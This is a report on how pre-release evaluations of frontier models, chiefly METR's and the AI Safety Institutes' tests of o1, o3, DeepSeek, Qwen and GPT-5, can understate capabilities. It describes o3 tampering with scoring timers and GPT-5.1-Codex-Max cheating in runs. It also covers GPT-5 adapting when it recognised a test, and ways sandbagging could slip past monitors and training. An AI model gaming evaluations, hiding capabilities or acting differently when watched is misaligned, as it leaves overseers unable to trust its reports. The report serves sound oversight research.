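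METR published its report on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI released o1, according to its *Evaluation reports* page. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, published on 12 February, METR found that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was about level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general autonomy tasks, while o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher. METR had found o1-preview no better than the best public model in September, but it now placed o1 above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the previous summer. These comparisons rank the models under METR's set-ups but don't measure how much more any of them could do.

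### Testing a checkpoint

In December, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, not the version OpenAI released or o1 pro, a stronger variant that uses more computing power on each answer. OpenAI had also run some of its own tests on an earlier version. The system card showed o1 doing worse than o1-preview on several tests, and some people took this to mean that the new model had got worse. thezvi wrote a full draft of a post before realising that many of the results did not describe the released model, and the finished post still wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1.

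An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on a checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well as the final model. By this account, the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and OpenAI had run its safety tests on a weaker model than the one the public got.

A result from a checkpoint can still be useful, but how far it carries over depends on what it is supposed to show. Let K_test be the best score the evaluators got from the checkpoint, K_use the best score that users' set-ups would get from the same checkpoint, and R_use the best score that those set-ups get from the released model. The elicitation gap is then

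G = R_use − K_test = (R_use − K_use) + (K_use − K_test)

The difference R_use − K_use comes from the extra training, and K_use − K_test comes from the evaluators' limited effort. If the checkpoint scored 40% in testing but would have scored 50% with users' better scaffolds, and the finished model scores 58% with those scaffolds, the gap is 18 points, with 8 from training and 10 from limited effort. To conclude from the checkpoint's score that the released model is below a capability threshold, the developer needs a safety margin that covers both. Using better scaffolds during the test would reduce only the part due to effort.

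For o1 the two parts were probably related. Many of the failures METR saw involved incorrect tool use, and a model that follows instructions better is likely to make fewer such mistakes. If METR's checkpoint resembled the one Roon described, the released model would have outscored it even in METR's scaffold. An ability METR saw in the checkpoint is much more likely than a failure to carry over to the released model, because further training seldom removes an ability outright. Training the model to refuse certain requests can, however, make an ability harder for users to reach.

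An evaluator cannot follow METR's advice to use the highest-performing version if the developer supplies only one early checkpoint. Accepting an early checkpoint does let evaluators start sooner, whereas waiting for the final model either shortens the test or delays the release. Testing an older version can be reasonable if the developer lowers its warning threshold enough that the older version would cross it before a later one became dangerous. One critic of the o1 tests said that OpenAI did not seem to be leaving any such buffer.

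### The joint government tests

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI) also tested o1 before release and ran into similar trouble. They report that the early version they received had problems calling tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warn that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. The report is not entirely clear about which version they tested, describing it in one place as the o1 released on 5 December and elsewhere as an early, pre-deployment version.

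The two teams worked during "a limited period of access". Staff first ran trial versions on a development set and fixed the problems they found. They then ran the full set of tests, saw that problems remained, returned to the development set to make these less frequent, and ran the full set again. A more hurried team might have skipped that second full run. The teams still expected users to discover further techniques that would improve the model's performance. They said a longer test with more resources and more agent designs would have allowed clearer conclusions.

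US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions where the player must find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. Averaged over all attempts, its success rate was about 35%, compared with 30%. The standard errors were 7 or 8 points, but every model faced the same challenges, and o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three that none of them did.

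Raising the limit of 100 messages would probably have widened o1's lead. When US AISI plotted success against the number of messages, o1 kept solving further challenges, while the other models' curves flattened more noticeably.

o1 looked weaker in UK AISI's tests. UK AISI chose 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Of those at the level of a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% in ten attempts, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. At the next level, equivalent to one to three years of cybersecurity experience, Claude solved 46%. o1's figure for that level is 46% in the report's summary but 36% in its detailed results. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best existing models at finding and exploiting software flaws.

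Some of these differences could easily be luck. o1 failed one of the easier challenges in all ten attempts, while each of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded once in ten. If o1 also had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

The same model therefore led in one institute's cyber tests and trailed slightly in the other's. The difference in tasks may fully explain this. But the report also warns that a scaffold may suit one model better than another, and that its error bars don't include how much the results might change with a different agent design. A margin of 8 points on a score covers only chance variation and the selection of tasks, though a reader could easily assume it covers everything the testers were unsure of.

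The scores may also be low because US AISI and UK AISI spent much less on each task than it would cost to have a person do it. Somebody willing to spend that much could buy many more attempts or let the agent work for longer. The testers did have one advantage over the public, because their version of o1 lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the release.

UK AISI said that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities in the time it had. It had tried only one type of agent and had not specialised it for particular tasks, although potentially stronger agent designs already existed. Its cyber tasks were also limited. Most were at the two lowest levels of skill, only two were at expert level, and none were at the level of a nation state's hackers, so the institute could not have detected nation-state ability with them even if it had had more time.

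US AISI (2024) had published a similar report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The institutes shared their first findings on o1 with OpenAI before its release, but said that nobody should read the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, which left that judgement to OpenAI.

### Could a model cross a threshold unnoticed?

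Some people who read METR's o1-preview results in September saw a problem for the whole system of thresholds. Thresholds are meant to give warning, but if evaluators need weeks with a new model to test it properly and the developer releases it after ten days, the warning may come too late. After the o1 results, thezvi argued more specifically that a company might unknowingly release a model that was only modest adjustments away from a dangerous level.

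In METR's defense, it had said that its results were not an upper bound and explained why. It had found no model that exceeded a dangerous level, and in September it had found none that exceeded what was already public. The critics did not think o1 itself was catastrophic either. OpenAI had rated it "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy. thezvi suspected that the low ratings came partly from poor elicitation, and would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a "medium" in more areas, but would have been surprised by a "high".

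OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. If o1 had really deserved a medium for autonomy, OpenAI could still have released it under those rules. But a mistake of the same size on a model that belonged just inside "high" would have allowed the release of a model the rules were meant to hold back. How much under-elicitation matters therefore depends on how close a model is to the threshold, which is hard to judge from a test that puts no upper bound on the model's abilities.

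METR's openness helps with this only if somebody acts on it. Its own guidelines call for a declaration that it knows of no easy way to improve a model's performance dramatically. METR could hardly have declared this for o1, since 70% of the failures were apparently spurious and perhaps half of those were fixable with little effort. By that standard the assessment was unfinished, as METR in effect said in a warning that also appeared in the system card.

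 The card came out together with the model, so outsiders learned of the warning too late to influence the decision.

The critics' argument is therefore sound as a criticism of the procedure, though o1 is weak evidence that testing had missed a dangerous model. Longer tests are one remedy, but OpenAI could also have told METR the tool format on the first day or applied a safety margin to the checkpoint's score. The government institutes also suggested watching how a model performs in real use after its release.

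The next OpenAI model METR assessed was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. METR again received an earlier checkpoint, one week before OpenAI released the model.

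## o3, DeepSeek and Qwen, 2025: limits of access and limits of staff effort

In 2025 METR assessed two groups of models under different conditions. OpenAI gave it early access to two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, before their release. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models were already public, so no release date limited how long METR could test them. In both cases METR thought more work on elicitation might have raised the scores.

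### METR's assessment of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 with a system card (OpenAI, 2025). According to the card, METR's work spanned 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a three-week evaluation before release. Both figures could be right if METR had access for three weeks and finished testing some days before the release. Either way, METR had longer than the week it had with GPT-4.5 or the roughly ten days it had with o1-preview.

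METR still considered the time short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, quotes METR as saying that it had tested o3 only "with simple agent scaffolds" and expected higher performance with more elicitation effort. METR's routine testing takes one to two weeks when little goes wrong, so 15 days left little time to build a scaffold suited to a new model.

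OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal test results and background for interpreting METR's own results. METR had partly lacked this information with o1. Outside evaluators as a group received early checkpoints and final release candidates, but OpenAI describes METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints.

METR put the 50% time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both were higher than those of any other public model METR had measured, and higher than it had projected from past progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier, had a time horizon of about 54 minutes. METR found this large advance even with simple scaffolds, and it expected that its figures were too low.

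METR's handling of cheating may have lowered them a little further. In roughly 1% of its attempts, o3 tried to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. On one task, which asked it to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by making the timing functions record an implausibly short time. METR gave successful hacks a score of zero, which is reasonable because o3 hadn't done the work, but it might have solved some of these tasks if cheating had been impossible. Since only about 1% of attempts were affected, this can't have lowered the average success rate by much more than one percentage point. It could have lowered the time horizon more if the hacks were concentrated in the long tasks, because few tasks determine that end of the curve.

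The hacks also raised the possibility of sandbagging, since a model that deceives its testers to raise its score might deceive them to lower it. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but the outputs would not necessarily have revealed it, and more days with the same tests would not have settled the question.

Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the same two models on 36 hacking challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The smaller o4-mini solved 14 easy challenges and 9 medium ones. Pattern Labs noticed that the model sometimes treated a minor setback as a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. A scaffold that kept a record of progress might have prevented some of this. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

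OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. METR did not think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk from o3 either, but it called capability testing before release "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI's summary of METR's report mentions possible additions to such testing, including tests during development, tests for sandbagging, and allowances for known elicitation gaps.

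### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

On 11 April 2025, five days before the release of o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised the report the same morning, and *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, by Cristina Criddle, at length. Criddle cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources. Some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. People familiar with the matter blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

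METR had 15 days with o3, which shows that access varied a good deal between testers and that METR's own access had not declined steadily since o1-preview. The large drop in access came between GPT-4 and the reasoning models. The amount of testing lost is harder to estimate, because the six months for GPT-4 are calendar time and Criddle did not report how many working days anyone spent on the model in that period.

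The article's only direct evidence that longer testing can find more comes from one unnamed person who had tested GPT-4. This person told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If this is right, testers with a few days could well have missed them. But the article does not identify the capabilities or explain why it took two months to find them. Testers might have found them by working longer on the same model, but they might also have received a newer version partway through or started work on that subject late. Only the first explanation would show that the extra testing itself made the difference. OpenAI's reply, as Criddle gives it, does not address the claim.

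A made-up example shows how much a short window could matter if the anecdote is typical. Suppose that a tester has the same small chance of making a particular discovery on every working day, and that the discovery takes 40 working days on average, or about two months. The chance of making it within w working days is then

1 − e^(−w/40)

The chance is about 12% in one working week, about 24% in the 11 or so working days of METR's 15-day window, and about 96% in six months. Real testing is less regular than this calculation assumes, and a single late discovery is poor evidence of the average. The anecdote suggests that days of testing are sometimes too few, but it can't be used to work out how many weeks would be enough.

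OpenAI replied that its evaluations were shorter because it had made them more efficient, including by automating tests. It said it tested its models thoroughly and mitigated their risks, especially the catastrophic ones. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation saves time in some parts of a test. Two months later, METR used o4-mini to search its test runs for cheating, so its staff could concentrate on the most suspicious ones. But the slow parts of METR's routine are the repairs and the human review. Automated tests also help little if the scaffold is wrong for the model, because a faster test still produces a misleading score.

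OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to test for misuse, for instance by fine-tuning a model on specialised virology data and then measuring what it could do. Criddle also wrote that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. People familiar with the tests said they were expensive because they required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that without such tests OpenAI and other companies might be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

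OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, but that it was confident its methods were the best it could do and that its reports described them openly. The point about the recipe is fair, since METR's own elicitation procedure was untested when METR published it. But the lack of a recipe is a weaker reason for leaving out the newest models. Greenblatt and colleagues had shown that training on a few good solutions can recover much of an ability that ordinary prompts miss. A developer that skips this step may therefore greatly underestimate its strongest model, for which an accurate estimate matters most.

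A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was bad practice for the company to test checkpoints and then release a different model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it released. That may have been true of o3, but it does not fit Roon's account that OpenAI had tested a weaker checkpoint of o1.

The pace of releases has increased since then. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". Chen wrote the memo to announce a reorganisation of the safety teams, shortly before Heidecke left the company in July 2026.

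### DeepSeek and Qwen, with no release date

METR published its results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. By then, Qwen2-72B had been public for about a year, and the newest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, for about a month at most. METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model. Yet its staff spent only about one working day per model on elicitation, less than they had spent on some earlier models. They used METR's Triframe scaffold, adjusted slightly for each model. METR warned that other scaffolds might bring out the models' capabilities much more effectively.

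METR capped each run at 8 million tokens for the two R1 models, which are reasoning models, and at 2 million for the other four. To see whether the caps were holding the models back, it worked out how they would have performed with smaller ones. For any limit x below the cap, the success rate is

S(x) = (runs that succeeded using at most x tokens) / (all runs)

METR turned these success rates into a time horizon for each value of x. If the time horizon stops rising well before x reaches the cap, a higher cap would probably add little. Based on a preliminary analysis, METR expected only Qwen2.5-72B to benefit substantially from more tokens. METR had trouble giving that model a larger budget because the service it used to run the model was unreliable.

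The token budget was probably not the main problem for the other five models, but METR had not necessarily found the best those models could do. A flat curve shows that one agent has stopped benefiting from more tokens, but a scaffold that made the model check its work or try a different approach might use the same tokens better. Building and testing such a scaffold takes staff time, and METR had spent only a day on each model.

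METR published these time horizons along with those it had measured for other models. The intervals reflect statistical uncertainty but not any gains a better scaffold might have produced.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | 2–11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 29 | 13–58 |
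| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 18–82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 | 9–35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 | 14–51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 | 28–89 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 | 11–42 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 | 46–169 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 78 | 35–152 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 | 13–64 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. DeepSeek-R1-0528's time horizon of 31 minutes was close to that of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Uneven testing effort could change this comparison. If a better scaffold had doubled DeepSeek's time horizon, the model would have passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published figure and appeared to lag by about three months. But the same work might also have raised Claude's score, and METR's later comparisons of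 scaffolds suggest that a doubling would be unusual. DeepSeek would have needed to triple its time horizon to match o3, so the conclusion that it was behind the best American models is fairly safe.

The DeepSeek and Qwen assessment also shows that an evaluator with plenty of calendar time may still do little elicitation. The number of working days spent on it, w, is roughly

w = n × f × d

where n is the number of people on the team, f the share of their time free for this work, and d the number of working days available. For o3, the approaching release limited d. For DeepSeek and Qwen, d was large and f must have been very small. In the example of the discovery that takes 40 working days on average, a single working day gives a chance of about 2.5%, and it makes no difference whether the team had a week or a year in which to find that day.

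METR's choice may have been sensible. These models were behind the frontier, METR called its evaluation preliminary, and more time on DeepSeek would have meant less time for stronger models. The assessment therefore shows that removing the deadline did not by itself lead to more work, but not that METR was unable to do more. METR did not repeat the tests with greater effort, so nobody knows how much spending only a day on them lowered the measured performance.

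There was some reason to do more, however, because anyone can download these models' weights and train them further, and METR's 2024 guidelines call for a larger safety margin in that situation. On the other hand, anyone can retest a public model later and correct a low estimate, though that doesn't help a developer that must decide whether to release a model next week.

### Evaluators' staff and workload

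METR had many other projects in 2025. Between 27 February and 16 April, according to its list of posts, it published evaluation results for GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3 and o4-mini. It also published the paper that introduced its time horizons and another on the tasks used to measure them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists evaluations of Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok 4, as well as the DeepSeek and Qwen models. That summer METR was also assessing GPT-5, to which OpenAI gave it longer access.

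A year later METR had 35 staff in total, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. The organisation also studies companies' safety measures and AI's effect on programmers' productivity, so far fewer staff were available to test any one model. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the money it needed but was limited by the difficulty of finding suitable people. Barnes ideally wanted a team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already restricted how many questions the team could study.

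METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. It takes no money from the leading AI companies or their employees, though it accepts computing power from them. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was similar to the companies' but came without shares, and thought clear regulation might persuade more of their employees to join. New staff would take time to help, since they need to learn METR's systems before they can do much of the repair work that slows down an assessment.

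METR's 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, describes some of that work. The person hired connects models to METR's scaffolds, runs them, debugs unfamiliar systems from their logs and looks for bugs in the transcripts, often for several evaluations at once. METR wants someone who can quickly find the small part of the work that brings most of the benefit. It also acknowledges that it does not yet consistently run its evaluations with the "scale, reliability, and speed" that a formal role in regulation would require.

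METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it was "investing heavily in hiring", but its work was also growing. It spent about three months of that year on a risk assessment covering several companies, and it was developing new tasks for its time horizons. Its November update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, lists eleven contributors. If METR's staff had not grown much since August, those eleven were nearly a third of the organisation, although some may have spent only a little of their time on the update.

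These figures describe one organisation, and the people interviewed were trying to recruit. The figures and interviews are still good evidence that money alone would not quickly increase testing. A longer access window would help METR most if staff had enough notice to keep the time free, or if the developer supplied a working scaffold and technical help from the start.

### Academic papers that test older models

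University researchers usually test models that are already public, so they too have no release deadline, but many of them still report on models that are no longer among the best. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they identified 18,574 that tested at least one named model in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning.

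To measure how far each paper was from the frontier, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the highest-scoring public model at the time of the test:

gap = (score of the best public model) − (score of the best model in the paper)

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by an estimated 4.07 points a year.

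The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of papers with full text available include that date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for the rest. For the 746 papers that include a date and cover a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. If the estimated dates were too late, the comparison would include models that did not yet exist when the researchers ran their tests, and the gap would look too large. Researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully. Both sets of papers show a gap, but 3.52 points is the safer figure for how far behind a well-documented paper is likely to be.

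A newer model can also perform badly if the tester switches off its reasoning or gives it no tools. The audit could measure only what researchers reported about these settings. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis may not learn that the test used a small model without web search, and that a hospital could already have bought a much better one.

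Gringras and Salahshoor give an example of how several modest handicaps could add up. If each of nine choices, such as the scaffold or the tools, leaves a model with a fraction r of its performance, and the effects are independent, the fraction left is

r^9

With r = 0.95 the model keeps 63% of its performance, and with r = 0.90 it keeps 39%. The paper also combines published scores into an example in which only about 12% remains. That figure is a poor guide to real losses, as the paper partly acknowledges, because some of the comparisons change the model as well as the set-up. For instance, the largest loss attributed to the scaffold also involves a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effects are also unlikely to be independent, since a good scaffold can make up for a weak prompt.

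Gringras and Salahshoor also lacked the staff time to read all 18,574 papers in their audit, so they used a DeepSeek model to extract the information and compared its answers with those of other language models on a sample of 150 papers. Their search missed papers that did not mention a language model in the title or abstract. From a sample of these, they estimated that they had found about 60% of the relevant papers in the subject areas they checked.

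The audit did not rerun any of the tests with a stronger model or a better set-up. It therefore shows that many papers are a weak basis for claims about what current AI cannot do, but not how many of those claims are false. A newer model with its reasoning switched on might fail some of the same tasks.

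## GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 2025 to 2026: checking whether the test missed something

When METR reported on o1 and o3, it warned that its scores were probably too low but could not say by how much. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, METR instead worked through the ways its test could have seriously understated the model's abilities, checked what it could, and asked OpenAI about the rest.

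### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), compared with the 15 days OpenAI reported for o3. METR assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead its testers or sabotage AI development, or acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans, which METR calls rogue replication. It judged all three unlikely. It also thought they would probably remain unlikely after one more improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5, which in effect added a safety margin to its conclusion.

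GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI's card rounds this to 2 hours 15 minutes and gives a confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. METR then checked whether the remaining failures were genuine. For at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, staff were confident that it failed because of the model's limits, not because of a bug or a badly written task. If every unsolved task had been faulty, METR could not have told GPT-5 from a much stronger model.

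OpenAI also let METR read GPT-5's reasoning in some of the tests. A monitor built on o4-mini found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. Staff who read runs saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed wrong. METR concluded that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, but that doing so strategically without getting caught was probably well beyond current models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

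METR could not observe how OpenAI had trained GPT-5, so it sent the company a checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had no evidence contradicting METR's main results and knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

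That last assurance is the most relevant to under-elicitation. With o1, METR had used part of its access to find out by trial and error what OpenAI could have told it. A developer's engineers usually know a new model better than outsiders do, so an honest answer from them may rule out more than several days of outside testing would. But the word "drastically" leaves room for moderate gains, and OpenAI could vouch only for techniques it had already discovered. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-deployment evaluations.

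METR also thought it had received access too late to prevent some of the harms it was checking for. Even before its release, a model can speed up research inside the company, or thieves can steal its weights.

### The checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a more detailed set of checks in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR allowed it 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, partly because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold spend more tokens on each action. METR also calculated what the time horizon would have been with smaller budgets, as it had for DeepSeek and Qwen. The gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest, so a larger budget would probably have added little on these tasks. UK AISI tested much larger budgets in 2026.

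METR then recalculated the time horizon under other assumptions:

| Assumption | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Successful cheating counted as success | about 3 h 48 min |
| Faulty tasks removed and cheating counted as success | about 5 h 15 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h |

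METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. Some assumed tools that the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. Removing them raised the estimate by about 28%, but METR warned that this procedure is heavily biased because it looked only for faults that had made the model fail. It would have missed faults that let a model pass without doing the work. Removing the same seven tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, so they did not explain why the two models scored so close together.

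A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs for cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. The estimate for the Codex scaffold is less reliable than the others because METR could not run that scaffold on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who assumed the developer's own scaffold was the best would have reported less than half the time horizon METR found.

METR also checked how long a time horizon its tasks could measure. It considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. Both figures are too high for any real agent, because they combine the agents' luckiest results and may include some cheating. Still, they suggest that the tasks could measure time horizons longer than 2 hours 42 minutes.

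To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Staff read 30 of them by hand and used a monitor on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all of which turned out to be false alarms. In an earlier test it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it had the same chance of catching each real case, independently of the others, the probability of missing all of k cases would be

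0.21^k

or about 4% for two cases and 1% for three. This would be strong evidence if real sandbagging looked like the artificial kind. It says little about a model that underperforms without mentioning it in its reasoning, and METR itself called its evidence on this point weak.

METR did all this under considerable time pressure. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after that, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. Work on the first checkpoint helped, because it produced the failed runs that staff read to find faulty tasks. A team without that head start would probably have had to drop some of the checks.

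### The argument from trend

None of these checks could show that METR had found the best set-up for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so METR added an argument that did not depend on any one score. Time horizons had been growing at a fairly steady rate for years, and the model's result of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the predictions of two trends METR had published, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. The result also matched other benchmark scores from OpenAI and METR's own impressions. METR scored the model by hand on two programming projects that would each take a person more than 20 hours, and it failed all five attempts, as GPT-5 had.

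METR then projected the trend six months ahead. Let h_0 be the model's time horizon, D the doubling time in days, and T the number of days after the release. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release, so the projected time horizon is

h(T) = h_0 × 2^((T + 60)/D)

With a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and T at 150 days, a doubling time of 210 days gives 5 hours 24 minutes, and a doubling time of 120 days gives about 9 hours. METR repeated the calculation over many resamples of its data and took a value near the top of the range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other ways of projecting the same trend would stay below 20 hours.

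METR thought even a 20-hour time horizon was too short for the dangers it was assessing. Speeding up research tenfold would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, and a model with a 20-hour horizon at 50% reliability might have a horizon of only about 5 hours at 80%. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks. Some agents could solve hour-long programming problems but still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated its benchmark as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, even though a score from one set-up is only a lower bound on what the model could score on the benchmark.

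The trend can reveal an isolated mistake. If METR had used a broken scaffold for one model, that model would probably have fallen visibly below the line. But the trend can't reveal a mistake that affects every model by the same factor. If METR's methods always brought out only half of a model's true time horizon, the measured values would still double at the same rate, and the projection would be half what it should be. METR's margin between 13 and 20 hours would not cover an error of that size, though the error might be offset if, as METR believes, agents do worse in practice than on its tasks.

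METR's conclusion assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. In May 2026, the early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview measured at least 16 hours. This result did not refute the November projection, which covered OpenAI's models, but one company's past growth was evidently a poor guide to how soon another might pass the same level.

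### When a failed attempt can support an upper bound

METR's argument depends on assumptions that Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out step by step. Redwood Research is an organisation that works on the safety of AI systems that might act against their developers. In the notation used for GPT-4, an evaluator who wants an upper bound needs good reason to believe that

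C_use ≤ C_test + M

where M is the safety margin. The essay asks when failed attempts to get more out of a model justify that belief, and its answer depends on whether the danger comes from people or from the model.

When the risk is misuse, the testers must be at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. The essay gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. If the contractors have more skill and working hours than the attackers would, and still fail, the attackers will probably fail too. This may stop being true as better scaffolds and training methods appear, so a developer must forecast those improvements or repeat the test. Repeating the test works only if the weights are secure, because the developer cannot withdraw a model that somebody has copied.

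The capabilities of a model acting on its own are harder to bound, because the model may perform worse in testing than in use. It might be sandbagging, be averse to a dangerous task, or imitate how a human would do the task when another method would suit it better. Training a model to help with every request, including dangerous ones, should remove habits that appear across many tasks, but it may not remove sandbagging that appears only on a few strategically important tasks.

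The essay offers two ways to deal with what remains. An evaluator can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, on the grounds that the model is unable to think of the strategy, that its scores fit the trend for earlier models, or that it does well and badly on the tasks one would expect. Alternatively, the evaluator can train the model directly on the dangerous kind of task. For this to support a bound, three things have to be true:

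- The model would also underperform on the training tasks, not only on the tasks in the final test.
- The training penalises underperformance. This fails if the model is better than the people who write the examples or grade the answers, because they cannot recognise its best work.
- The training actually removes the behaviour. A model might avoid ever trying its best strategies during reinforcement learning, in which case the training has nothing to reward.

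Researchers can test the training method on password-locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, but according to the essay, they can only check recovery up to a level they already know the model can reach.

METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max meet some of these conditions. The relevant users were OpenAI's own engineers, who could use the model to speed up AI research. METR's few staff could hardly put in more work than those engineers, so the comparison depended on OpenAI's assurance about elicitation, and the wording of that assurance changed between the two models. OpenAI said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance, while for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it said it had shared any such technique with METR. The second assurance is sufficient if METR had time to use whatever it received. METR did not independently verify the assurances and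 said it assumed they were true.

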